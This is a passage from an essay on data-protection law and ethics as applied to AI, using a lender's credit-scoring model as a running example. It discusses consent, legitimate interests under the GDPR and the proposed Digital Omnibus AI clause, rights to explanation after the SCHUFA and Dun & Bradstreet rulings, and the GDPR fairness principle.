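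Consent would be more credible if an outside health service ran the programme and managers never learned who had joined. The lender might instead look for another legal ground, but heart-rate readings used in this way are health data, so it would also need an exception under Article 9. Meeting both requirements would not settle whether it is right to take such readings from people who cannot refuse. Some workplace measures need not depend on consent. For example, an employer can reasonably require anyone entering a chemical tank to wear a gas detector, which protects the wearer and records nothing about her body.

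### Old posts in a language model

In 2011, a woman wrote on a public forum about her depression and her brother's drinking. Years later, a company used the forum to train a language model. *Privacy in the Age of AI* asks readers when they consented to their Reddit posts being used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

She almost certainly did not consent in the legal sense. Accepting a forum's general terms is not consent under the GDPR, and consent to one purpose does not extend to another. The company would need a lawful basis other than consent.

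Ethically, she accepted that strangers would read her posts. It is a stretch to say that she also tacitly agreed to the training, because silence counts as consent only where a convention gives it that meaning, and no such convention about language models existed in 2011. The company might claim that she would have agreed if asked, but it has an obvious interest in believing so, and it could have asked some forum users to find out.

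The lack of consent does not prove that the company wronged her. Many people accept that doctors need no elaborate consent for harmless procedures, and if her posts only made the model very slightly better at English grammar, it is hard to say what she lost. The case would be different if the model could repeat her story along with her username. *You Still See Me* (2024) points out that language models can also infer sensitive information from text without obvious identifying details. Even if she had fully consented to the training, she could not have consented on behalf of her brother.

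*Privacy in the Age of AI* describes an artist who found that LAION, a dataset used to train image generators, contained photographs she believed were in her private medical record. Her complaint is stronger than that of the woman on the forum because she had not chosen to show the photographs to strangers at all.

### Why refusal still matters

These problems do not make it acceptable to ignore a refusal. A patient may refuse a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and doctors still may not force it on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to question whether autonomy can be the whole basis of informed consent, since his refusal counts even though it is uninformed. A valid refusal therefore requires less understanding than valid consent. If an applicant declines to share her shopping records because she wrongly thinks they contain her bank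 password, the lender should correct the mistake, but it may not take the records if she still declines.

Barocas and Nissenbaum also want to keep consent but give it a smaller role. In medical research, people sign a consent form only after experts have judged that the study is worth its risks, so the signature is not their only protection. The lender could similarly decide whether a use of shopping records would be fair to applicants before asking anyone to agree to it.

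What people can refuse also matters. In the diabetes example, users could decline to answer the question, but the app still made a prediction about them. If it let them refuse the prediction too, someone with diabetes could keep her condition private even though 5,000 others had disclosed enough for the app to infer it. This would work only if neither the app nor the lender treated her refusal as a sign that she was ill.

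## Lawful processing and the balancing of interests

A firm that cannot reach people to ask for consent, or would rather not, often relies on legitimate interests, the lawful basis in Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. Using this basis comes closer to making a moral judgement than using the other five, because someone has to compare what the firm gains with what the data subject stands to lose. A manager could therefore argue that the firm does its ethical thinking as part of its legal work.

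### The three conditions

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its final guidance on this basis on 10 November 2026. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), a controller must assess three conditions, and document the assessment, before it starts processing:

1. **Legitimate interest.** The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real at the time, not speculative.
2. **Necessity.** The controller could not reasonably achieve its purpose just as effectively in a way that restricts people's rights less.
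3. **Balance.** The data subjects' interests, rights and freedoms do not override the controller's interest. The controller considers the effect on them, what they could reasonably expect, and any extra measures that would limit the effect.

Suppose the lender wants to replace the vendor's credit-scoring model with its own, trained on the records of 100,000 past borrowers. Losing less money on bad loans is a lawful and specific interest, whereas "innovating with AI" would be too vague. The necessity condition excludes names and phone numbers, which don't help predict repayment. If 20,000 records produced an equally accurate model, it would also exclude the other 80,000.

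The balance is harder to judge. A woman who repaid her loan four years ago may expect the lender to keep her file for legal reasons, but not to use it to price other people's loans. But the training doesn't affect her loan. The lender could strengthen its case by removing identifying details, writing to past borrowers in advance and leaving out anyone who objects. It would also have to show that training is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the records.

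The EDPB advises controllers neither to treat legitimate interests as a last resort nor to choose this basis because it seems less constraining than the others.

### Commercial interests in court

The Dutch data-protection authority fined the Dutch tennis association for selling members' details to a sports retailer and a gambling company, on the view that an interest is legitimate only if a law recognises it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading in October 2024 (case C-621/22). Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment* (2024) reported that the Court confirmed that purely commercial interests can be legitimate. But the Court observed that the association could have asked its members first, and that a gambling company's offers might put them at risk of addiction.

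In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court considered how Facebook combined its users' data with data from other websites and apps. Meta argued that it had a legitimate interest in personalising the advertising that pays for the service. The Court held that users could not reasonably expect their data to be processed for this purpose without their consent, even on a free service, and that their interests overrode Meta's. It also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its product could justify processing on such a scale.

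A firm's wish to make money can count as a legitimate interest, but the firm may still fail on necessity or balance. The tennis ruling also shows that, under the necessity condition, a firm may have to ask for people's consent if doing so would serve the purpose just as well.

### How far the balance resembles ethical weighing

Before opening a flatmate's post to find an overdue gas bill, someone might ask whether there is a good reason to open it, whether a phone call would do instead, how the flatmate would feel about it and whether she would expect it. The legal test requires a firm to ask similar questions about people it will never meet, and to write down the answers. An engineer who had never thought about past borrowers' expectations would now have to consider them.

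But the lender judges its own case. In a sense everyone who makes a moral decision does this, which is why people ask whether they would accept their own reasoning in the other person's place. The lender's staff can ask the same question, but their employer profits if they decide in its favour. A data-protection authority may later disagree with their assessment, but it may never examine it.

Article 6 also does not require the lender to ask the people affected what matters to them before it completes the balancing test. The lender must tell them which interests it is pursuing, and they can object. But without asking them, it might record a slight loss of privacy and never learn that some past borrowers who struggled to repay dread further contact with the firm.

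The wording also allows a third party's interests to weigh in favour of the processing, but only the data subject's interests to weigh against it. A lender can therefore count the benefit of a more accurate score to its investors, but the harm a refused loan does to an applicant's children has no obvious place in the balance unless the lender treats it as part of the applicant's own interests.

Article 6(1)(f) also does not specify how to add up small effects on many people, and it refers to "the data subject" in the singular. Suppose the new model saves the lender €500,000 a year and mildly bothers each of the 100,000 past borrowers. If the lender compares its whole gain with one borrower's annoyance, it will almost always win. If it counts everyone's annoyance, the gain is only €5 a year per borrower, and many borrowers might want more than that for the use of their records. Philosophers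 disagree about whether minor losses to many people add up in this way.

Finally, the test covers the processing of data, not the worth of the product. Two lenders could use the same model on the same kinds of data, one to offer cheap emergency loans and the other to offer expensive loans that most customers later regret. A conscientious assessor at the second lender could mention the regret as an effect on applicants. But because the regret comes mainly from the loan rather than the data processing, a less conscientious assessor could leave it out and produce a file almost identical to the first lender's.

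### Training AI on personal data

Developers of AI systems already use legitimate interests widely as a legal basis. The French data-protection authority, CNIL, says in its guidance *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026) that controllers will most commonly rely on this basis. It adds that consent is often difficult to obtain on a large scale or when a developer collects data indirectly.

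The EDPB (2024) issued Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It addresses when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a controller can justify relying on legitimate interests when developing and when deploying a model, and what follows if a model was trained unlawfully. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, so storing no readable records is not enough. Developers can rely on legitimate interests if they meet the three conditions, and one relevant factor is whether people know that their data are online. Measures to protect people count in the developer's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

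A firm that buys and deploys someone else's model, as the lender does, should check, in a way appropriate to the risks, whether the developer trained it lawfully. However, if the model really is anonymous, the developer's breach in training it does not make it unlawful to run. The lender could then lawfully profit from records the vendor had no right to use, and the borrowers in those records might reasonably feel they still had a complaint.

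The Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test to Meta in May 2025. A German consumer organisation had asked it to stop the company from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. It also gave weight to the posts already being public and to users' ability to object or make them private. The court ruled in urgent proceedings, after a provisional examination.

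Such reasoning works less well for people whose posts a developer copies from other companies' sites. A woman who wrote about her depression on a public forum in 2011 may no longer have an account there, and she has no relationship with the company training the model. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published as a draft for consultation in July 2026, address this practice. Scraping means automatically copying large amounts of data from websites, often without the knowledge of the people concerned. The draft recommends that developers set precise criteria for what they collect, skip sites that clearly oppose scraping, and use synthetic data where feasible. Under the draft, developers may not have to inform people individually if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. This concession is sensible, but someone who doesn't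 know that a company has her data is unlikely to object.

### The AI clause in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to write this use of legitimate interests into the GDPR. Its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal contained a new Article 88c, which would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The processing would still have to be necessary and pass the balancing test.

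The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position on this more than once. They rejected the article in their draft of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data-protection authorities, which had supported the idea in February provided that the law included safeguards. By 21 May the idea had returned in a weaker form, according to *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

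The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a working document of 11 June, sets out why the Council's Cypriot presidency preferred to mention AI only in a recital, as an example of a possible legitimate interest. The presidency argued that the safeguards in Article 88c largely repeated existing duties and that special conditions for AI would depart from the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. It also argued that singling out one lawful basis could suggest a hierarchy among the six, and that a special rule might prejudge the balance of interests in individual cases.

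Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the article, now numbered 88bis. The governments approved it on 21 October as part of their common position. The table compares the two proposals with the present law. Its entries for the Council's version draw on Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*.

| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests as a basis for AI | Possible, but the text does not mention AI | Expressly possible for development and operation | Expressly possible for development and operation |
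| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Mainly where the basis is legitimate interests or a public task; compelling grounds can defeat it | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the lawful basis |
| Special category data left in training data | No exception specific to AI | Exception where removal is not feasible | Exception for data collected incidentally; the firm deletes what it finds or, if it can't, keeps it out of outputs and away from third parties |

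The right to object in the Council's version could help loan applicants. At present, an applicant cannot object to the scoring if the lender relies on the loan contract as its legal basis. If Cornelißen reads the Council's text correctly, the applicant could object whichever legal basis the lender chose. But the Commission's version would have been stronger in another respect, because the lender could not have overridden the objection.

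#### Reasons for and against

Ireland's minister for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said that the package would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reported. Supporters of the AI clause also want legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, describes the Commission's version as one of the package's gains, because uncertainty about the legal basis has held back AI development in Europe. The practice is common but contested, and a small developer is less able than Meta to afford a court case.

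The privacy group noyb, founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, thinks the clause does far more than clarify. In noyb's *AI* (2026), Schrems calls it "digital expropriation" and predicts that AI companies' profits would typically prevail over people's right to privacy. The group argues that companies could use decades of chats and posts, including those of people who were never their customers, and that the promised safeguards only restate duties that already apply.

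The complaint about safeguards has some merit, and it resembles the Cypriot presidency's own criticism of the earlier article. But noyb also claims that processing in the context of AI would become lawful automatically. Cornelißen's reading is more plausible, since the clause refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test. However, people could start to apply the test differently. ETUCE, the teachers' unions' federation, warns in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that a special article may create a presumption that AI development has great value for society, and so tilt the balance against students and staff. If the GDPR names AI development as a legitimate interest, a court may well hesitate to find that a borrower's interests override it.

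Several governments also had objections. According to Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data and to anonymise that data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia thought the clause would breach technological neutrality. The worry is that a law naming particular technologies needs amending whenever a new one appears.

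Of these four, only Estonia voted against the common position, along with Germany and Austria. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany objected to the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment. Germany had also pressed for looser data-protection rules during the negotiations, so the three votes should not all be counted as protests against AI training.

Others doubt the economic case. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the Commission's AI provisions would create new uncertainty, which large companies with many lawyers can handle better than small ones. He cites the Commission's estimate that all its simplification packages together would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, or about 0.07% of the EU's economic output. That figure excludes gains from better AI, the main benefit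 supporters expect from this clause.

None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators, who are working through more than 1,500 amendments, disagree. Aura Salla, a conservative, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection.

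### When the law changes and the effects do not

The woman who wrote about her depression in 2011 also described her brother's drinking problem. That is health data about him, and he did not publish it himself. Under the present Article 9, a company that trained a language model on the forum would struggle to find an exception covering him. Under the Council's text, the company could keep the passage in its training data if it had not sought such information and could not delete it, as long as the model did not reveal it. If the company already prevents the model from repeating the story, the amendment would make keeping the passage lawful without changing anything for the brother.

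An argument against equating lawfulness with rightness follows:

1. The amendment makes an unlawful practice lawful.
2. It does not change what the practice does to anyone.
3. Whether a practice wrongs people depends on what it does to them.
4. The amendment therefore changes whether the practice is lawful but not whether it wrongs anyone, so lawfulness and rightness are different properties.

The argument works whether or not the practice is wrong. If the company wrongs the brother both before and after the amendment, then afterwards it wrongs him while complying with the law, so the identity claim is false. If it never wrongs him, then before the amendment it broke the law without wronging him. The second case is a problem for the floor claim, though its defenders can reply that the company had a duty to obey the law while it was in force.

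Compliance staff can disagree with a change in the law. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports a survey of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services, of whom 64% opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. Some may have feared legal confusion, but those who thought the change would be unfair to customers were judging it by a standard outside the law.

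The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because legislation can affect what is right. Nobody owes the state exactly 20% of their income until a parliament sets the rate, and afterwards someone who pays 15% cheats everyone else. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree about justice still need common rules, and that legislation deserves respect because it settles such disputes while taking each side's views seriously. Reasonable people disagree about AI training. Some care most about useful models that everyone can share, and others about control over what they once wrote. If elected representatives decide between them after a proper debate, the brother may have to accept the result, just as the company would have had to accept a ban.

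This reply is right that the third premise is too simple. A fair democratic decision can change what people may reasonably demand of one another, even if the direct effects of a practice stay the same. But this does not make lawfulness the same as rightness. The reply relies on a moral principle about why democratic decisions deserve respect, and that principle gives less support to decisions that legislators make carelessly or that ignore the people affected. The Cypriot presidency itself noted that many governments were concerned about the missing impact assessment.

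Permissions also settle less than duties do. When a parliament sets a tax rate, it tells people what they owe, but repealing a law against adultery does not tell spouses that they may cheat on each other. The AI clause is a permission, so it would leave each company to balance the interests itself. Legislators would have decided that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but not whether this company should keep this passage about the brother.

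If Article 88bis becomes law, the lender could cite it to a past borrower who asks what right the lender has to train a model on her records. But the lender could not use the article to explain why it refused to exclude everyone who asked to be left out, because the article would not prevent the lender from excluding them.

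## Explanations to clients and to the people affected

A vendor's promise to explain its AI to clients does not cover the people on whom the clients use it. The two groups are easy to confuse because they are often the same people. Someone who buys a fitness app is both its customer and the person it makes recommendations about. With a credit-scoring model, however, the client is the lender and the people affected are the applicants.

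*SMEs and Explainable AI*, by Wright, Zhou and colleagues, describes how the researchers Yishan Zhou and David Danks divide the audience for explanations into three groups. Engineers need to know how the computation works. Users, such as the lender's staff, need to know what inputs the system requires and when they can rely on it. "Affectees", such as the applicants, may need only a non-technical account of how the output depends on the input.

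Suppose the vendor trains the lender's staff for two days and gives them a manual listing every input, figures on how well the model predicted past defaults, and a screen that breaks down each applicant's score. The lender then refuses an applicant and emails her: "We base our decisions on a range of factors, including information about your finances." She cannot tell whether the lender got her income wrong, refused her because of her debts or confused her with someone else. The vendor has kept its promise, but nobody has told her what the lender's screen shows about her score.

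### Explanation as customer service

Wright and colleagues interviewed eight people, mostly founders, from small Australian firms that build or use AI. Five of them also answered a follow-up survey. Most saw some need for explanation, but they generally valued it insofar as it helped the business, for instance by winning customers' trust. One admitted that the firm's algorithm might be no better than its competitors' and thought the firm's advantage lay in how it presented information. Several believed that customers cared about accurate results rather than how the system produced them.

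Firms commonly worried about trade secrets. One was considering removing explanations from its customer interface because they revealed a lot to competitors and few customers seemed to want them. A minority of the firms revealed nothing about their systems. One interviewee's firm had not documented its system because it could not think who would read the documentation. Such a firm may be unable to explain a decision a year later, even if it wants to.

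One interviewee thought that everyone the system affects should get an explanation. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of these views is, and some of the firms' customers were probably also the people affected. But if explanation is commercially worthwhile only when it builds customers' trust, the vendor has a reason to explain the model to the lender, while the lender has little reason to explain it to applicants it has just rejected.

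### The duties in Articles 12 to 15 and 22

The applicant's rights under the GDPR do not depend on whether she is anyone's customer. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller to inform her at different times:

- under Article 13, when the lender collects data from her;
- under Article 14, normally within a month at most, when it obtains data about her from elsewhere, such as a credit agency;
- under Article 15, whenever she asks, including after a refusal. The lender normally has a month to reply.

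Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR all require the controller to disclose the purposes of the processing and who receives the data. If the controller makes automated decisions, it must also disclose this and, "at least in those cases", give "meaningful information about the logic involved", the significance of the processing and its envisaged consequences for the person. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language.

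Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on special category data.

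If the lender employs someone who actually reconsiders every application, its decisions may fall outside Article 22, and the GDPR then does not clearly oblige it to explain the logic of the score. The applicant can still get a copy of her data, including the score. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive narrows this gap for consumer loans by requiring member states to give applicants a right to a clear explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision.

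### The dispute over a right to explanation

Before the GDPR applied, lawyers and philosophers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it did not, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). The only explicit mention of "an explanation of the decision reached" is in recital 71, which is not binding. The European Parliament had wanted the phrase in a binding article, but after negotiations it remained only in the recital. Wachter and her co-authors also pointed out that a controller must provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before it makes any decision, so it can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, which suggested to them that it requires no more. They called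 the result a "right to be informed" and regretted that the law did not go further.

Selbst and Powles replied in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017) that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whether or not the articles use that phrase. They argued that information is meaningful if it means something to the person who receives it and helps her exercise her rights. They also doubted that general and particular explanations are as separate as their opponents supposed. If a model always returns the same score for the same data, someone who understands the model and knows the data can work out why it produced a particular score.

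Those who argued for a right to an explanation of individual decisions had the better account of what the information is for, which is to let people contest those decisions. An applicant who knows only that the lender considers income and debts can hardly contest a decision about her own. The opposing argument from recital 71 was still a good one, because legislators who move a phrase out of an article usually do so for a reason.

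### When a score is a decision

The first major ruling on Article 22 concerned a credit score. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells banks and other firms estimates of how likely people are to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the decisions. The clients generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so nobody was both able and obliged to explain it to her.

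The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed this gap in case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm must qualify for one of its exceptions even if nobody has objected.

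The ruling depends heavily on that finding about the banks. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used it. Another agency could argue that its clients rely less on its scores. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the practical question for the industry is whether agencies can find affordable ways to keep their ratings outside the rules. Applicants gain something if clients really do start to weigh other evidence, but if clients merely add a sentence about human judgement to their procedures, applicants lose their right to an explanation and get nothing in return.

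Unlike SCHUFA, the vendor in the lender's case is not a controller for the scoring, so the lender has to provide explanations to applicants. Before buying the model, the lender should therefore get the vendor to agree to supply whatever those explanations will require.

### What the controller must explain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the content of the explanation. A mobile operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided suggested that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

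An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the agency should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

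The Court of Justice chose a less technical standard. It held that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her personal data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. A firm must explain even a complex system. In a case like this one, a national court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. According to the subtitle of the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

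Selbst and Powles were right on the main point. The Court based the right to an explanation on Article 15 and used recital 71 to interpret it, so the recital's lack of binding force did not matter much. Their opponents were right that the law does not require firms to publish their algorithms, and that the clause in Article 15 is tied to decisions under Article 22. The idea of telling people what would have changed the result also owes much to Wachter and Mittelstadt, who developed it with Chris Russell soon after the original dispute.

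A firm can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. The lender's applicant may never see the model's exact weights, but the lender cannot refuse her an explanation just because the weights belong to the vendor.

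Regulators have since applied both rulings. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application, then rejected it about a minute later. The authority found that no human had taken part. In September 2025 it prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring the customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent. The authority accepted that the supplier needed its own automated check to enter into contracts, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. In the same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for sending boilerplate replies to people whose credit card applications it had automatically rejected.

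### Three explanations of one refusal

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a request for at least three things: how the score came about, what would have changed it, and why the lender's rule is a reasonable one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model adds and subtracts points, and that the lender refuses everyone who scores below 620. An explanation of how the score came about could read:

> You scored 600. Everyone starts with 650 points. You gained 5 for your income and lost 15 for your debts, 10 for two late payments, and 30 for moving home three times in two years.

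An explanation of what would have changed the result is shorter and does not mention the arithmetic:

> If you had not moved home in the past two years, you would have scored 630 and we would have approved the loan. Having no debts would not have been enough by itself, since you would have scored 615.

A justification would have to defend the rule:

> About one in eight people who score below 620 fail to repay, and at our interest rates we would lose money on them as a group. We count moves because frequent movers miss more payments than others with the same income and debts. Some people move for reasons unrelated to reliability, but we still count moves because ignoring them would make loans more expensive for everyone else.

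From the first explanation, the applicant might discover that the lender recorded a correction to her address as a third move. From the second, she learns that paying off her debts now and reapplying next month would not help. Only the third gives her the lender's reasons for the rule, so that she can dispute them. She might reply that she moved because two landlords in a row sold the flat she was renting, and that a lender that knows this happens could ask applicants why they moved.

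| Explanation | What the applicant can do with it | Position under the GDPR if the decision is solely automated |
|---|---|---|
| How the score came about | Find errors in her data or in how the lender used them | Required, but without the full formula |
| What would have changed it | Decide whether to change something before reapplying | Can be enough for a credit profile, if a court finds it clear enough |
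| Why the rule is justified | Dispute the rule | Not required in this form, though the lender must state its purposes and lawful basis |

Article 5 requires fair processing, so the lender may have to defend its rule to an authority, but this is different from owing the applicant a defence. British guidance comes closer to the third kind. Wright and colleagues report that the UK's data-protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute list six types of explanation. One concerns fairness and would show a rejected job applicant that the system had not discriminated. The AI Act has its own right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

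Even an accurate explanation can mislead. The lender could truthfully write that the applicant would have scored 625 without her debts and late payments, and leave out the moves, which lowered her score the most. She would then pay off her debts, believing they had been the main problem. The Court requires that people be able to understand which of their data the firm used, which should rule out this omission, but a firm can still mention the moves only in the last line.

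The breakdown above is exact because the invented model only adds and subtracts. For a neural network, the lender would usually need a second program to estimate how much each input mattered, and the estimate may not match what the network did. Wright and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in high-stakes cases firms should stop explaining opaque models after the fact and use models that people can interpret directly. She considers it a myth that such models must be less accurate. One of the Australian interviewees nonetheless asks clients, but not the people the model will assess, to choose between a model that predicts extremely well and one that the firm can explain, and reports that the clients are always torn.

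### Open decisions that still wrong people

The manager may now claim that the lender's decisions are ethical because they are transparent. Imagine that the lender which exploits desperate borrowers explains itself to one of them:

> We charge you 29% because our model predicts that you will accept any rate and will skip meals rather than miss a payment.

The letter is clear, complete and true, and it tells the borrower more than most lenders would, but the lender still wrongs her. Few of its competitors would dare to send such a letter, which is a good reason to make lenders explain their decisions. They will abandon some decisions rather than justify them in writing to the person concerned. But this effect depends on the lender being embarrassed by its reasons, and a lender whose borrowers have nowhere else to go may not be.

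A defender could object that the letter is not really transparent because it offers no acceptable justification. But then the manager would have to show that a decision was right before calling it transparent. Stretching "fair processing" to cover every wrong has the same flaw.

Not every unexplained decision is wrong. A bank that blocks a stolen card acts well even if it keeps the exact trigger secret from thieves, though it owes the customer some account afterwards of what happened. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh grounds a moral right to explanation in people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", meaning their ability to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. That interest explains why the lender should answer the refused applicant even when its decision was correct. It also suggests a more modest defence of transparency,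 which is that explanation, though it does not make a decision right, gives people the means to contest a wrong one.

### Drivers who asked for their data

Drivers for ride-hailing platforms have used access requests to seek explanations of automated systems. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their personal data and for information on how the platform's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems.

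In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

These cases strongly support the modest defence. The platforms held nearly all the evidence, and without a right to see some of it the drivers would have had little more than suspicions. But the drivers could also appeal to a rule against significant decisions made by machine alone, and to a court with the power to enforce it. The borrower who pays 29% has a perfect explanation, but if the law permits the rate, she can only try to persuade the lender that it is unfair.

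Contesting a decision also takes time. The woman in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which concerned a contract worth €10 a month, won a ruling in October 2019 that the agency had told her too little. In February 2025 the Court of Justice was still answering questions about what the agency had to tell her. People can share the burden by pooling their requests, and as a group they can look for patterns that a single applicant can't see from her own score. According to datenschutz notizen, noyb coordinated requests by 2,440 people concerning the credit agency CRIF and evaluated more than 40,000 records of queries about them.

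At present, people do not have to justify a request for their personal data. In *FT* (C-307/22), decided in 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain a first copy of his dental records for free even though he wanted it to sue his dentist. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, as Turki explains, would give firms broader grounds to resist a request that serves a purpose other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Some protection against abuse is reasonable, since a hostile ex-employee can take up days of a small firm's time. But people often discover a breach of data-protection law only because they were looking for something else.

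Researchers Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, writing for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposal to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. They concluded that workers might have to write more specific requests, fight refusals or hire lawyers to obtain information their employer already has. Ponce Del Castillo warned that a worker could be "right about unlawful surveillance and still be unable to prove it". The institute serves trade unions, so it is likely to emphasise the risks to workers, and courts might interpret the new grounds for refusal narrowly. Even so, a driver preparing a claim for lost earnings would have to expect a dispute about their motives before seeing any data.

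The proposal would also change Article 22. At present, a firm's argument that a contract made automation necessary is weaker if a human could have decided just as effectively. Under the amendment, that alone would no longer defeat the argument. According to the study, Uber could then have argued that it needed automated fraud detection to perform its contracts with drivers, even if an employee could have done the checking. Drivers flagged by the system could still demand that a person intervene, but only after losing access to their work, and only if they knew that a machine had made the decision.

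## Fairness to individuals and between groups

A refused loan applicant who receives a full explanation of her score can check the lender's figures and dispute its reasons. She cannot learn from it whether the lender wrongly refuses people from her ethnic group twice as often as others, because that requires comparing many applicants. The GDPR requires controllers to process personal data fairly, but it is not obvious that this requirement extends to such comparisons.

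### What "fairly" means in Article 5

Article 5(1)(a) requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent. Other articles set out what makes processing lawful and transparent. But the lawyers Maynard and Harrington note in *It's just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle* that the text contains very little guidance on fairness.

At a minimum, fairness rules out deception. If the lender offers a "free budget check" and secretly uses the answers to set interest rates, it has deceived people, whatever lawful basis it claims. Fairness also involves respecting people's reasonable expectations. If the lender's phone app checks which other apps are on the phone and lowers the score of anyone who has a gambling app, disclosing this on page nine of the privacy notice might protect the lender from a charge of deception, but few applicants would expect it.

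In its 2020 guidelines on data protection by design, the European Data Protection Board takes the broader view that processing is unfair if it misleads or surprises people, harms them without justification, or unlawfully discriminates against them.

Ausloos and Clifford divide the GDPR's fairness principle into procedural fairness and a fair balancing of interests. *Substantive fairness in the GDPR* (Häuselmann and Custers, 2024) observes that the regulation mostly treats processing as fair if the controller has followed the procedural rules. It argues that such processing can still be unfair, so the principle must also have substantive content. *Scalable Fairness* (Malgieri, 2025) proposes that the demands of fairness should grow with the imbalance of power. On this reading, the only lender in a poor town would owe its applicants more than a lender with twenty competitors.

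If authorities adopted Malgieri's reading, the lender that charges desperate borrowers as much as they will accept would probably breach Article 5. But this reading is a proposal, so a lender whose lawyers prefer a narrower one can follow their advice until an authority or a court disagrees.

### Discrimination law and group fairness

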